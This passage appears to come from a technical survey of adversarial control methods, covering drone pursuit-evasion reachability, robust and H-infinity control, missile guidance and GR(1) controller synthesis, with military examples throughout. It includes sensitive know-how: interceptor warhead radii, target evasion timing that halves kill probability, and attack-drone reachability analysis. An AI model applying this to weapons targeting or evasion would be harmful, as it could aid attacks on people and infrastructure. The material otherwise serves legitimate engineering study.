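Let the drone's speed be at most *v* and the pursuer's at most *w*. The pursuer's position relative to the drone changes at the rate *b* − *a*. He lowers the value fastest by flying straight at the drone, and the drone limits the loss by flying directly away:

*H* = *v*|∇*V*| − *w*|∇*V*| = −(*w* − *v*)|∇*V*|

If the pursuer is faster, *H* is negative and the minimum with zero has no effect. The equation becomes *V*ₜ = (*w* − *v*)|∇*V*|. At time 0 the value is the distance minus *r*, the capture radius, so it rises by one metre for every metre of distance and |∇*V*| is 1. Each second of chase therefore costs the drone *w* − *v* metres, and a chase of length *T* gives

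*V* = distance − *r* − (*w* − *v*)*T*

With *v* = 30 m/s, *w* = 40 m/s, *r* = 20 m and *T* = 60 s, this is the distance minus 620 m. The drone is safe if the pursuer starts more than 620 m away, and detection at 1,000 m leaves it a margin of 380 m. For a pursuer at 45 m/s, the formula gives the 80 m margin from the first section. (The formula stops applying below −20 m, because a distance cannot be negative. The value then stays at −20 m, and the pursuer still wins.)

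The first section showed that running straight away works from far enough out. Solving the game shows that no maneuver works from closer in. A 40 m/s pursuer who keeps heading for the drone closes the gap by at least 10 m every second, whatever the drone does, so from 600 m he catches it within 58 s.

*Pursuit-Evasion Games in Dynamic Flow Fields via Reachability Set Analysis* (Sun, Tsiotras and colleagues) expresses capture in terms of one reachable set lying inside another, which gives a quick check. In 60 s the drone can reach any point within 1,800 m of its start, and the pursuer can cover any point within 2,420 m of his, counting the capture radius. The drone's circle lies inside the pursuer's when they start 620 m apart or less. Sun and colleagues developed their method for players in winds and sea currents, but a steady wind that carries both aircraft equally would move both circles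 together and leave the 620 m threshold unchanged.

### Working backward on a grid

Few games have a solution this simple. For the rest, a program stores the value at the points of a grid and works backward from the end of the chase. The drone's chase can illustrate the procedure because it can be described by one number, the distance.

Suppose the grid points are 100 m apart and each time step is 5 s. At time 0 the value is 580 m at a distance of 600 m and 680 m at 700 m. The program compares neighboring points, finds a slope of 1, and works out the best command for each side. With these commands the gap closes at 10 m/s, so the program lowers each value by 50 m and moves back 5 s. After 12 steps it reaches the start of the chase, where the value is −20 m at 600 m and 80 m at 700 m. A straight line between these two values crosses zero at 620 m, which is the edge of the safe set.

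More complicated games require a time step that is short compared with the time the state takes to cross a grid cell. Near a kink, the slope to the left of a point differs from the slope to the right, so Mitchell's solver computes several slope estimates on each side and uses the least jagged.

The finished table of values provides both the safe set and a controller. States with positive values are safe. In each state, the slopes of the values determine which command achieves the maximum in *H*. The drone measures its state, looks up the slopes and applies that command. It doesn't always need to do this, because it can follow any command deep inside the safe set. *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (Mitchell, 2004) describes such a filter for aircraft, which changes the evader's command when necessary to keep the pursuer out of the unsafe set.

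*toolboxLS 1.1*, the manual for Mitchell's solver, includes an "acoustic capture" game in which the evader must slow down near the pursuer. In this game, the unsafe set surrounds a pocket of safe starting states. Tracing paths back from the moment of capture would probably miss this pocket because it never touches the capture region, but the solver's grid computation finds it without special treatment.

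The main drawback of using a grid is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates that a game among 15 vehicles would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value in larger games, such as the ten-variable pursuit in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026).

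### Two aircraft with limited turns

Real aircraft cannot reverse direction instantly. Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a game between two aircraft that fly at constant speed and control only their steering. The manual calls the example "now infamous" because it appears so often in the literature.

Both aircraft fly at speed 5 and can turn at up to 1 radian per unit of time, and a collision occurs when they come within 5 units of each other. The state has three parts: the pursuer's position ahead of the evader (*x*₁), his position to the side (*x*₂) and the difference between their headings (*x*₃). With *v* for the common speed, *a* for the evader's turn rate and *b* for the pursuer's, the dynamics are

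ẋ₁ = −*v* + *v* cos *x*₃ + *a* *x*₂

ẋ₂ = *v* sin *x*₃ − *a* *x*₁

ẋ₃ = *b* − *a*

The first two lines contain terms in *a* because the coordinates turn with the evader. Each pilot's best command is nearly always the hardest possible turn, and the slopes of *V* determine whether that turn is left or right.

The units are arbitrary. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, explains that only the ratio of the capture radius to the turning radius matters, and here the ratio is 1. Two drones flying at 30 m/s with a 20 m capture radius would therefore have a turning radius of 20 m, which requires about 4.6 times the acceleration of gravity. One unit of time would be two-thirds of a second.

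If these drones could turn instantly, neither could catch the other unless they started within 20 m of each other, because their speeds are equal. With limited turns, an evader flying toward the pursuer needs time to get out of the way, so the unsafe set bulges out in front of the evader. The set stops growing after about 2.6 units of time, or 1.7 s for the drones, so a pursuer that cannot force a capture within that time cannot force one at all.

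This game makes a good test because it has an independent solution, which the engineer A. W. Merz worked out in 1972. Mitchell adapted that solution to produce points on the boundary of the unsafe set and compared about 240,000 of them with the solver's results. On the finest grid in his 2004 report, the average error was 0.0019 units (under 1 cm at the scale of the drones), or about 1% of the width of a grid cell. The largest error was 0.21 units (about 80 cm). It shrank as the grid became finer, but more slowly than the cells did, so its ratio to the cell width rose from 0.88 to 1.27.

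The comparison is strong evidence that the solver works, but weaker evidence that it works for a chase between unequal aircraft, because Merz's solution applies only when both aircraft have the same speed and turn rate.

Mitchell and colleagues also tried the model on real air traffic. They took about 1,600 pairs of aircraft from the records of the control center for northern California and Nevada and checked whether one aircraft entered the other's unsafe set. They reported that the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. Mitchell's slides on a one-hour sample from the same center list 25 detected conflicts and two false alarms. Even with every other aircraft treated as a pursuer, false alarms were evidently rare, including relative to the number of conflicts. But no pilot in the sample was trying to cause a collision, so the trial did not test the model against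 hostile flying.

### Reaching a target as well

Survival alone rarely completes a mission. In a reach-avoid game, one side must reach a target and stay out of the failure set on the way, while the other side tries to stop it. Let *h*(*x*) be positive inside the target. The score for a flight is then

max over arrival times *s* of min{ *h*(*x*(*s*)), the smallest *g* up to time *s* }

For each possible arrival time, the formula takes the smaller of two values: how far inside the target the drone is at that moment, and its smallest safety margin up to then. The score is the largest result over all arrival times, and it is positive only if the drone reaches the target without being caught.

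Suppose the drone must reach a landing spot within the 60 s and a 40 m/s pursuer starts 1,000 m to the east. The pursuer's best defense is to reach the spot first, so the drone should fly straight there. If the spot is due west, it can be up to 1,800 m away, the farthest the drone can fly in that time. The limit falls to about 1,100 m due north and 420 m due east, toward the pursuer. The drone therefore can't reach a landing spot 500 m to the east, even though it could evade the same pursuer for 60 s with 380 m to spare if it only had to avoid capture.

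The same mathematics applies to an attack drone trying to reach a power station past an interceptor. The defenders can swap the roles and compute the positions from which their interceptor is certain to stop the drone. They should then give the information advantage to the drone, because they do not control its choices.

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) widens the range of tasks the method can handle. Earlier theory covered five tasks separately, including avoiding a failure set, reaching a target and doing both. The paper defines a general task in which the system must either reach a target by the deadline or be in an acceptable final state at the deadline, and must stay within its limits until it does either. All five earlier tasks are special cases of this one, and the underlying equation stays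 the same.

For the drone, this allows a specification such as "land within 60 s, or still be flying when the pursuer gives up". Solving for landing and escape separately could miss some safe states, because the pursuer may be unable to both guard the landing spot and catch the drone. The drone may then be sure that it will either land or escape, without being able to choose which. The value of the final state can also come from a later task. For example, engineers could first solve the flight home from every position, then use the result to score where the drone ends up after the chase.

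### A correction after 21 years

The central theorem of the 2005 paper states that the unsafe set is exactly the set of states where *V* is zero or less. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (July 2026) that the theorem also requires the motions available to the opponent to form a convex set, meaning that if he can produce two motions, he can also produce every mixture of them. This condition holds automatically if his command enters the equation of motion linearly and its range has no gaps.

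Their counterexample is a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed toward a single point it must not touch. The vehicle can push itself sideways at any speed up to 1, while the opponent can push it only at speed 1, either left or right. By switching rapidly between the two, the opponent can bring the vehicle as close to the point as he likes, so the value is zero and the state is unsafe according to the old theorem. But the state is safe, because the opponent cannot hold the vehicle exactly on course for the point. As soon as it drifts to one side, the vehicle can push the same way at full speed, and the opponent can never bring it all the way back.

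That mistake was on the cautious side, but a related one in work on reaching targets was too optimistic. For targets that include their own boundary, some theorems credited the system with success when the value was exactly zero. Hirsch and colleagues give a case in which the vehicle must hit a single point and the opponent can push at any speed up to 1. The opponent watches which way the vehicle starts to push, then pushes the same way for the rest of the game, making the vehicle miss by a tiny amount. Jaime Fisac and Claire Tomlin, who co-wrote the correction, had also co-written a 2015 paper with this error, and Tomlin had co-written the 2005 theorem.

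Under the corrected theorem, a state is safe only if its value is strictly above zero, so a tie goes to the opponent. In the drone's chase, a pursuer who starts exactly 620 m away therefore wins. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners need not be immediately concerned, and they are probably right, since the errors affect only states whose value is exactly zero and a grid solver is rarely that precise. Still, engineers relied on an incomplete proof for two decades, and anyone who approves a weapon on the strength of a newer proof should allow for the possibility that it is incomplete too.

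### What the proof depends on

The theorem describes the exact solution of the equation, but the drone uses a computed approximation. Mitchell and colleagues designed their solver for accuracy rather than caution, so it can err in either direction and may mark a slightly unsafe state as safe. Engineers can require a margin larger than the likely error, such as 2 m instead of zero, but that margin is hard to choose when the game has no independent solution to check against. Methods from viability theory can guarantee that the error is on the safe side, although they locate the boundary only to within a grid cell.

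The controller also has to know the current state. In the drone's chase, the estimate of the pursuer's bearing can be fairly rough. If the drone misjudges the bearing and flies in the wrong direction, it still escapes a 40 m/s pursuer from 1,000 m if the error is below about 63°. Against a 45 m/s pursuer, the limit is about 29°. Late detection matters more. When the two aircraft fly straight at each other at a combined 70 m/s, the gap shrinks from 1,000 m to the critical 620 m in 5.4 s. The game with limited turns requires a more accurate estimate, because a small change in the pursuer's position or heading can switch the right command from hard left to hard right. The basic theory assumes that the drone sees both perfectly at every instant.

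The model must also get the dynamics right. The 5 s turn that doomed the drone against a 45 m/s pursuer would use up only 150 m of its 380 m margin against one at 40 m/s. The drone would survive, but only a model that includes turning can establish this in general. Leaving out one of our own options is less serious. In one of the air traffic conflicts, the controller separated the aircraft by ordering one to descend, which the flat two-aircraft model does not include. The model was therefore too pessimistic, but this did no harm. A flat model also leaves out a pursuer's ability to dive to gain speed, and that omission can make a dangerous state look safe.

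Engineers who are unsure of a parameter in the dynamics, such as the drag on their own aircraft, can treat it as another input the opponent controls. The guarantee then holds for every value in the stated range, even if the value changes from one instant to the next. No real opponent can change the drag this way, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this treatment may be excessively pessimistic for quantities that stay constant or change slowly.

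## Robust control and bounded disturbances

Robust control treats an opponent as a disturbance of limited strength, like wind, that keeps pushing the system off course. Designers want to know how large the resulting error can become. When the equations of motion are linear, they can calculate this without a grid, so the method handles far more variables than the reachability computations of the previous section.

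Suppose a small drone has to stay above an enemy truck on a straight road. Its error *e* is how far it lags behind the truck in metres, and it flies forward at 2 m/s for every metre of lag. The driver chooses the truck's speed *w*. The lag grows at the truck's speed and shrinks at the drone's:

*e*′ = −2*e* + *w*

If the truck never exceeds 10 m/s, a drone that starts overhead never lags by more than 5 m, because at that distance it is also flying at 10 m/s. A truck that can do 20 m/s gets at most 10 m ahead. However the driver varies his speed, the largest possible error is half the largest disturbance. Engineers call this ratio the peak-to-peak gain. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) expresses it as the area under the absolute value of the system's response to a single sharp kick. Here the effect of a kick fades as e^(−2*t*), so the gain is 1/2.

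A wrong estimate therefore matters much less here than it did in the chase. If the truck is 10% faster than the envelope allows, the maximum lag is 10% larger. In the chase, an error of more than about 3% removed the guarantee.

### Energy and peaks

H-infinity control, probably the best-known robust method, limits the energy of the error rather than its peak. Energy here means the square of a signal added up over time. For a system that starts with no error, the guarantee is

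∫ *e*² d*t* ≤ γ² ∫ *w*² d*t*

for every disturbance *w* of finite energy. A smaller γ means that disturbances have less effect. For the drone, the smallest valid γ is again 1/2.

*Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) turns this inequality into a zero-sum game by moving both terms to one side. The opponent gains one point for each unit of energy in the error and loses γ² points for each unit of energy in the disturbance. The guarantee holds if some controller limits the opponent's best score to zero. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) uses the same game to derive the optimal controller and the worst-case disturbance. For linear motion, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation of the previous section reduces to a matrix equation, which is why the method scales so well.

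At γ = 1/2, the truck driver can at best break even. If γ were any lower, he could keep increasing his score indefinitely by driving at a constant speed. The drone's designers could halve γ by correcting at 4 m/s per metre of lag, but the drone would then overreact to errors in its camera's measurements. Some systems have a lower limit on γ. *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) warns that the controller may not exist if γ is too small. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), which applies the game to a quadrotor, notes that the game's solution is known to match the H-infinity controller only under special conditions such as linearity.

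An energy limit and a peak limit allow different opponents. A truck that drives at 10 m/s for a minute uses 100 × 60 = 6,000 units of energy. An opponent limited to 6,000 units could use nearly all of them in a burst of about a second that peaks at 155 m/s and opens a gap of 39 m. No truck can do that, so the energy limit makes the drone defend against impossible driving. The energy limit also gives little protection against a driver who keeps going for a long time. After an hour at 10 m/s, the truck has used 360,000 units, and the inequality alone would allow the drone to lag by 50 m for 36 s. The peak limit still keeps the lag within 5 m.

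Most physical bounds on a military opponent, such as top speed and maximum acceleration, limit peak values. An energy limit better suits an opponent with a limited supply, such as a battery-powered jammer. Designers can also minimize the peak-to-peak gain directly, which *System Level Synthesis* (2019) formulates as a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimization problem to solve. *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (2025) proves both kinds of bound within one framework, including for systems with partly uncertain models.

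### When the drone runs out of speed

The proportional guarantee holds only if the drone can always fly as fast as its rule demands. If the drone's top speed is 15 m/s, the lag still stays within 7.5 m when the truck is limited to the same speed. But if the truck drives steadily at 20 m/s, the drone reaches its top speed after 0.7 s, and the lag then grows by 5 m every second without limit. After a minute it is about 300 m, while the linear formula still predicts 10 m.

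Engineers call this saturation. In the chase, the drone is saturated from the start, so it has a guarantee only because the pursuer eventually stops chasing it.

If the shortage is temporary, a controller that anticipates its own limit can do better. In *Optimal Guidance with Terminal Intercept-Angle Constraints and Acceleration Bounds*, Azaryahu and Shaferman (2026) designed a guidance law for a missile that must hit a maneuvering target from a chosen angle. The law predicts when the missile will reach its maximum acceleration and has it maneuver earlier to compensate. When the missile reached that maximum, it missed by substantially less than it did under laws designed without the limit.

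### Invariant sets, tubes and barrier functions

H-infinity control does not directly handle constraints such as saturation. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the problem that other robust methods address, which is to find commands within the system's limits that keep it in an allowed region forever despite any bounded disturbance.

A robust invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves under any disturbance within the bound. For the drone and a 10 m/s truck, the lags from −5 m to 5 m form such a set. Engineers compute the set in advance from the model, the controller and the bound on the disturbance, so the drone does no extra computation in flight. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) does this for one spacecraft approaching another. As the bound on the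 disturbance grows, the set shrinks until it is empty. The calculation covers only states where the controller follows one fixed linear rule, and larger invariant sets generally exist, so the mission may still be possible when the computed set is empty.

Tube-based predictive control lets the system replan in flight. At each step, the system solves an optimization problem for a nominal path, the path it would follow without disturbance, and carries out the first command. A simple feedback rule, like the drone's 2 m/s per metre, corrects any deviation from the nominal path. The tube is the region around that path that the real system cannot leave.

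Suppose the drone may film the truck from anywhere within 50 m, and its planner treats the truck as parked. The truck's motion can shift the drone up to 5 m from its planned position, so the planner must keep that position within 45 m of the truck. The planner must also reserve 10 of the drone's 15 m/s for corrections, which leaves 5 m/s for the plan. If the truck could drive at 15 m/s, the planner would have no speed left.

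These reserves guarantee that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves this for nonlinear systems, provided that each plan ends in a robust invariant set. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that, for these systems, the tube must also absorb the difference between the linear model and the real motion. The reserve of speed matters just as much. In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), the theorem rules out saturation only if the controller's largest possible command is within the machine's limit. Otherwise, engineers have to check separately that saturation never occurs.

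A control barrier function works as a filter on commands from another controller or a human pilot. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter lets *h* fall, but more slowly as *h* approaches zero. At each instant, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted command closest to the requested one. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) describes the robust version, which adds a margin for the worst disturbance.

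For the filming drone, *h* could be 50 m minus its distance behind the truck. If the filter lets *h* shrink by at most half its value per second, the drone's forward speed *u* must satisfy

*u* ≥ 10 − 0.5*h*

where 10 m/s is the margin for the truck. At 20 m from the truck, the drone may back away at up to 5 m/s. At 50 m, it must fly forward at 10 m/s or more. As long as a permitted command always exists, the drone never leaves the 50 m zone.

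With a 20 m/s truck, the first number in the formula becomes 20. Beyond 40 m, the drone would then have to fly faster than its 15 m/s limit, so the filter has no valid command. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) describes this risk of large disturbance bounds and adds that almost all robust designs require the designer to know the bound. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, avoid this requirement with an extra term that acts as a growing resistance. They tested it in simulations of a simple linear system and a car's cruise control. Their proof still assumes that the disturbance is bounded, and no filter can make a 15 m/s drone keep up with a 20 m/s truck.

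A hand-picked *h* may also exclude safe states unnecessarily. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that the value function from reachability analysis is a robust barrier function and covers the largest possible safe set. But computing that value function is the computationally intensive step that a hand-picked *h* avoids.

### Guidance against a turning target

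Missile engineers have long designed interceptors against targets with bounded acceleration. One widely studied guidance law, DGL1, comes from solving a game in which both sides have such bounds. The interceptor continually estimates the zero-effort miss, the distance by which it would miss if neither side maneuvered any more, and turns as hard as it can to reduce it. If the interceptor can outturn the target and responds quickly enough, it can guarantee a direct hit from any state within a region that narrows toward the moment of impact.

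Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Unified Estimation-Guidance Framework Based on Bayesian Decision Theory*, give a formula for the largest zero-effort miss at which an interceptor can still guarantee a hit. They assume that the interceptor can accelerate sideways at up to 45 g and the target at up to 20 g, and that each flies at 2,500 m/s. The limit is 83 m with one second left, 15 m with half a second left, and about 20 cm with a tenth of a second left.

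That guarantee requires perfect information. In the simulations, the interceptor measured only the direction to the target, with noise, and the target reversed its turn once. To kill the target 95% of the time, an interceptor using DGL1 needed a warhead with a lethal radius of 10.1 m. A version that accounted for the uncertainty of its estimates needed 7.09 m, and one that also steered to get better measurements needed 5.73 m.

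Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance*, used the same acceleration bounds and got 15.7 m for DGL1. A law that allowed for a fixed delay in detecting the target's turn needed 10.4 m, and their new law, which estimates the delay during flight, needed 8.5 m. The two figures for DGL1 probably differ mainly because of the estimator, the software that infers the target's motion. The first study's estimator was based on a model in which a reversal comes late in the engagement, when reversals do most harm. The second study's model made a reversal equally unlikely at every moment. If so, several metres of the first result depend on a behavioral assumption about when the target will turn.

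In theory, an interceptor with perfect information hits every time, but the target can exploit the delay without exceeding its 20 g limit. In *Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance*, Mudrik and Oshman (2026) tested a DGL1 interceptor whose warhead had to pass within about half a metre of the target. It killed 61% of targets that reversed at a random time during the 3 s engagement, but only 34% of those that reversed between 1.5 and 2.5 s after it began.

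### When the opponent isn't like the wind

In everyday engineering, "noise" can mean either a bounded disturbance or a random one. Unlike a random model, a worst-case bound already covers a malicious opponent.

Mudrik and Oshman (2025), in *Bang-Bang Evasion*, compared random and deliberate target maneuvers in 10,000 simulated engagements per strategy, with the interceptor limited to 27 g and the target to 9 g. When the target's acceleration drifted randomly, as in the Singer model that engineers commonly use to test interceptors, the average miss was 0.40 m. When the target chose each turn to increase the expected miss, the average was 2.55 m. For a warhead with a lethal radius of 1 m, the kill probability fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. The defender would need 11 independent interceptors to restore it to 0.9.

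Part of this gap exists because the random target rarely turned at its full 9 g. A target that always turned at 9 g but reversed at random times caused an average miss of 1.75 m and a kill probability of 0.4. Choosing when to reverse therefore halved the kill probability again. The simulation let each side know the other's acceleration commands. Mudrik and Oshman consider this conservative for the target, because a real interceptor probably couldn't learn the target's commands.

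Treating the opponent as a bounded disturbance is adequate when he can only push and the bound covers his hardest push. It suits tasks such as holding a position in a strong wind or in the wash of a hostile helicopter. But the truck driver can also hide under a bridge while an identical truck drives out the other side. The drone may then stay within 5 m of the wrong truck, and its controller would register no error.

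The driver can also exploit the drone's goal. Because the drone is guaranteed to stay within 5 m of the truck, he can lead it anywhere, including over an anti-aircraft gun. If he parks and his passengers carry a missile launcher into the woods, the drone stays over the empty truck with zero error. None of these moves appears in the equation for *e*, so no bound on *w* covers them.

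## Synthesizing controllers as a game against the environment

Many military tasks depend on discrete decisions, such as which gate to guard and when to return to recharge. Reactive synthesis builds controllers for such tasks. An engineer writes down what the system must do and what it may assume about its environment. The environment is everything the system doesn't control, including any opponent. An algorithm then treats the system and the environment as players in a game. If the system can win against every behavior the assumptions allow, the algorithm returns a winning strategy, which becomes the controller. Otherwise, it can return a counterstrategy, a rule by which the environment defeats every possible controller.

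### Writing the task in temporal logic

Engineers usually write these specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It extends ordinary logic with operators for how a situation changes from one step to the next:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* holds at the next step |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| G *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
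| *p* U *q* | *q* holds eventually, and *p* holds until then |
| GF *p* | *p* holds again and again, without end |

For a robot that guards a gate, the specification might be G(intruder at gate → robot at gate). This is a safety property, so any failure happens at a definite step. GF(robot at charger) is a liveness property, which no finite record can refute because the robot may still arrive later.

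Liveness assumptions about an opponent are easy to satisfy and often useless. Any pursuer with a finite fuel tank will eventually give up the chase, but one that flies at 45 m/s and gives up after 70 s will have caught the fleeing drone at about 65 s. The assumption needs to set a deadline for the pursuer to give up, which engineers can express as a safety property by adding a clock to the specification.

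### A patrol on a small grid

A fence with a gap at each end separates two rows of five cells. An intruder walks along the upper row and a patrol robot drives along the lower one. In each round, the intruder stays put or moves one cell sideways. The robot sees what he did, then also stays put or moves one cell sideways. The intruder breaks in if, after the robot's turn, he is at a gap and the robot is not directly opposite him.

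There are 25 combinations of positions, or states. In eight of them the intruder has already broken in, which leaves 17. To find the winning region, the algorithm uses an operation called Pre. For any set of states *W*, Pre(*W*) contains the states from which the robot can answer every move of the intruder with a move that leads into *W*. The algorithm starts with the 17 states and repeatedly deletes those that are not in Pre of the current set:

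- The first pass deletes six states in which the intruder is one step from a gap and the robot is too far away to reach it in time. This leaves 11.
- The second pass deletes four states in which the intruder is in the middle column and the robot isn't. From the middle, he can run for whichever gap is farther from the robot. This leaves seven.
- The third pass deletes two states in which the intruder is next to a gap and the robot is already at that gap. He can turn round and win the race to the other end. This leaves five.

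A fourth pass deletes nothing, so the computation has reached a fixed point. The robot wins from the five states in which it is directly opposite the intruder, and its winning strategy is to copy his moves. With *S* for the 17 starting states, the usual notation for this computation is

ν*W*. *S* ∩ Pre(*W*)

where ν means "start with every state and delete until nothing changes". Each pass looks one turn further back from a break-in, just as the grid solver for the drone's chase worked back 5 s at a time.

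The deleted states also provide the counterstrategy, because the intruder needs n turns to break in from a state deleted on pass n. Developers use counterstrategies to find faults in their specifications. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study with a toy robot, used them to help explain why a specification was unachievable.

Small changes to the rules can remove the guarantee. If the intruder can move two cells per turn, the winning region is empty after two passes. It is also empty if both players move one cell but the robot has to move first. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot being able to see and respond to each move before the intruder makes another.

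### Recurring goals and GR(1)

Suppose the robot must also keep visiting both ends of the fence to check the locks. The intruder can defeat it by standing still in the middle, because the robot has to stay opposite him. The task becomes achievable if the engineer assumes that the intruder also keeps visiting both ends, since the robot then reaches them by staying opposite him.

In full LTL, solving such a game can be extremely expensive. Pnueli and Roni Rosner published a synthesis method for full LTL in 1989, but its running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A bound that grows like this is about 4 billion at length 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ at length 10. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, therefore proposed a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is an implication from recurring assumptions to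 recurring goals:

(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ)

The patrol has this form, with two assumptions about where the intruder goes and two goals for the robot. A GR(1) specification can also contain starting conditions and safety rules for both players.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in a longer paper with the same title, write that people had dismissed synthesis as hopelessly intractable because full LTL requires so much computation. They prove that solving a GR(1) game with *N* states takes on the order of *mnN*² steps, each of which computes Pre for a set of states. For the patrol, this is about 2,500 steps. The number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the specification, so 20 variables give about a million states. The method still handled two small industrial circuit designs, which they call the first realistic industrial examples.

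For one assumption *p* and one goal *q*, the winning region is

ν*Z*. μ*Y*. ν*X*. (*q* ∩ Pre(*Z*)) ∪ Pre(*Y*) ∪ (not *p* ∩ Pre(*X*))

where μ means "start with no states and add until nothing changes". A state can qualify because the goal holds there and the system can stay in the winning region, or because the system can move closer to the goal. It can also qualify because the assumption does not hold there and the system can keep the game in such states. This last part of the formula is necessary, because the robot must be allowed to wait while the intruder stands still. But it also allows the robot to win by preventing the intruder from ever meeting the assumption.

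### Controllers that falsify their assumptions

As the first section described, a system can win by making its environment break an assumption. For example, a patrol robot's specification might assume that an intruder hiding in a doorway will come out again and again. The robot can then park in front of the doorway, trap him and never have to patrol again. If the commander wants the intruder trapped, the specification should list capture as a goal.

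*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Its example is a maze with two rows of three cells, in which only the middle column connects the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. It may assume that another robot, which can block its way, keeps visiting the other two corners. The two robots could take turns in the middle column, but the GR(1) tool slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot waits for the other to move up, drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The other robot can then no longer visit that corner, which violates the assumption, so the first robot wins without reaching its own goals.

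Majumdar and colleagues require a non-conflicting strategy, meaning one that always leaves the environment able to meet its recurring assumptions. To compute such a strategy, they change the last part of the formula above so that the system may wait in states where the assumption fails only if some possible continuation leads toward the goal. The bound on the number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states.

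In practice, the new strategies took longer to compute and were much larger. For a maze with 20 rows of three cells, the standard algorithm took 21 s to produce a 64-state strategy that blocked the other robot, while the new one took 201 s to produce a 5,799-state strategy that did not. Much of the difference in size came from the task itself. When the researchers made blocking impossible by letting the other robot jump over the first, the standard strategy had 3,926 states and the new one had 6,000.

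The non-conflicting strategy leaves the other robot a way to meet the assumptions made about it in the model, but a real robot may not be able to use that way. Majumdar and colleagues describe a robot that must first return to one corner to recharge, while the synthesized strategy leaves only the other corner open. Requiring a non-conflicting strategy can also rule out useful moves against an enemy, because a robot that must always leave the intruder a way out of the doorway can't trap him there.

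GR(1) tools also protect the system's own safety rules. Suppose the robot must never leave its sector, but leaving would let it block the intruder's only exit. Under a plain implication, the robot could break its rule and still win, because the intruder could then never satisfy the recurring assumption about him. Bloem and colleagues prefer a strict version, in which the system must obey its safety rules as long as the environment has obeyed its own. The tool slugs uses the strict version but still produced the blocking strategy in the maze, where the robot could make the assumption fail without breaking any rule.

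Engineers can also look for the problem before a robot moves. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that uses slugs to generate robot controllers. Before synthesis, the pipeline can replace the robot's task with an impossible goal. If the robot can still win, it can do so only by making an assumption fail, and the software identifies the assumptions responsible. After synthesis, a second program searches the strategy for deadlocks and for loops from which the robot can never reach its goal. If the program confirms such a defect, the pipeline does not build the controller.

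The second check proved necessary. Conner and colleagues compared several ways of writing specifications for a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated logistics robot and a quadcopter. One way of assuming that retried actions are treated fairly led to strategies that satisfied the specification but could loop forever. The quadcopter also flew under synthesized controllers. In these specifications, the environment determines whether the robot's actions succeed or fail, because of a closed door or a broken camera, for example. Such failures aren't timed to do the most harm, so the flights are limited evidence about how a controller would perform against an enemy.

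### When an assumption fails anyway

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room as long as every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the robot may stop cleaning altogether, just as the air traffic system in the first section could stop serving all planes. An engineer might prefer a separate promise for each room, such as "if this door keeps opening, keep visiting this room", but GR(1) cannot express a list of such promises.

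Earlier work on robust synthesis looks for a strategy that achieves as many goals as possible when some assumptions fail, while still treating the environment as an adversary. Krishna and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for a robot vacuum cleaner. An adversary could open a door while the robot is far away and shut it whenever the robot approaches, so no strategy would get the robot into that room.

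They instead compute a separate strategy for every subset of the assumptions, so 10 assumptions require 1,024 strategies. As the robot works, monitors estimate which doors will keep opening, and the robot picks a strategy at random, favoring those that fit the estimates. In the tests, it settled on the right subset within a few hundred steps.

The proof that this works assumes that the environment is not an adversary. Unless the robot blocks a door, its actions must not affect which doors keep opening. The time between openings must also have an upper limit. A vacuum cleaner's owner probably meets both conditions. An enemy who controls a gate can open it often enough to mislead the monitors, then shut it when the robot arrives. The pessimistic analysis is more useful for a military robot because it shows what the enemy can prevent.

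Other methods change the specification after a violation. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes earlier work that weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, then searches for guarantees the system can still achieve. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to help repair a robot's controller when the environment breaks a safety assumption. These repairs can help only if the system survives the first violation. On the patrol grid, an intruder in the middle who unexpectedly moves two cells reaches a gap before the robot can, so the repair would come too late.

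### Assumptions that software proposes

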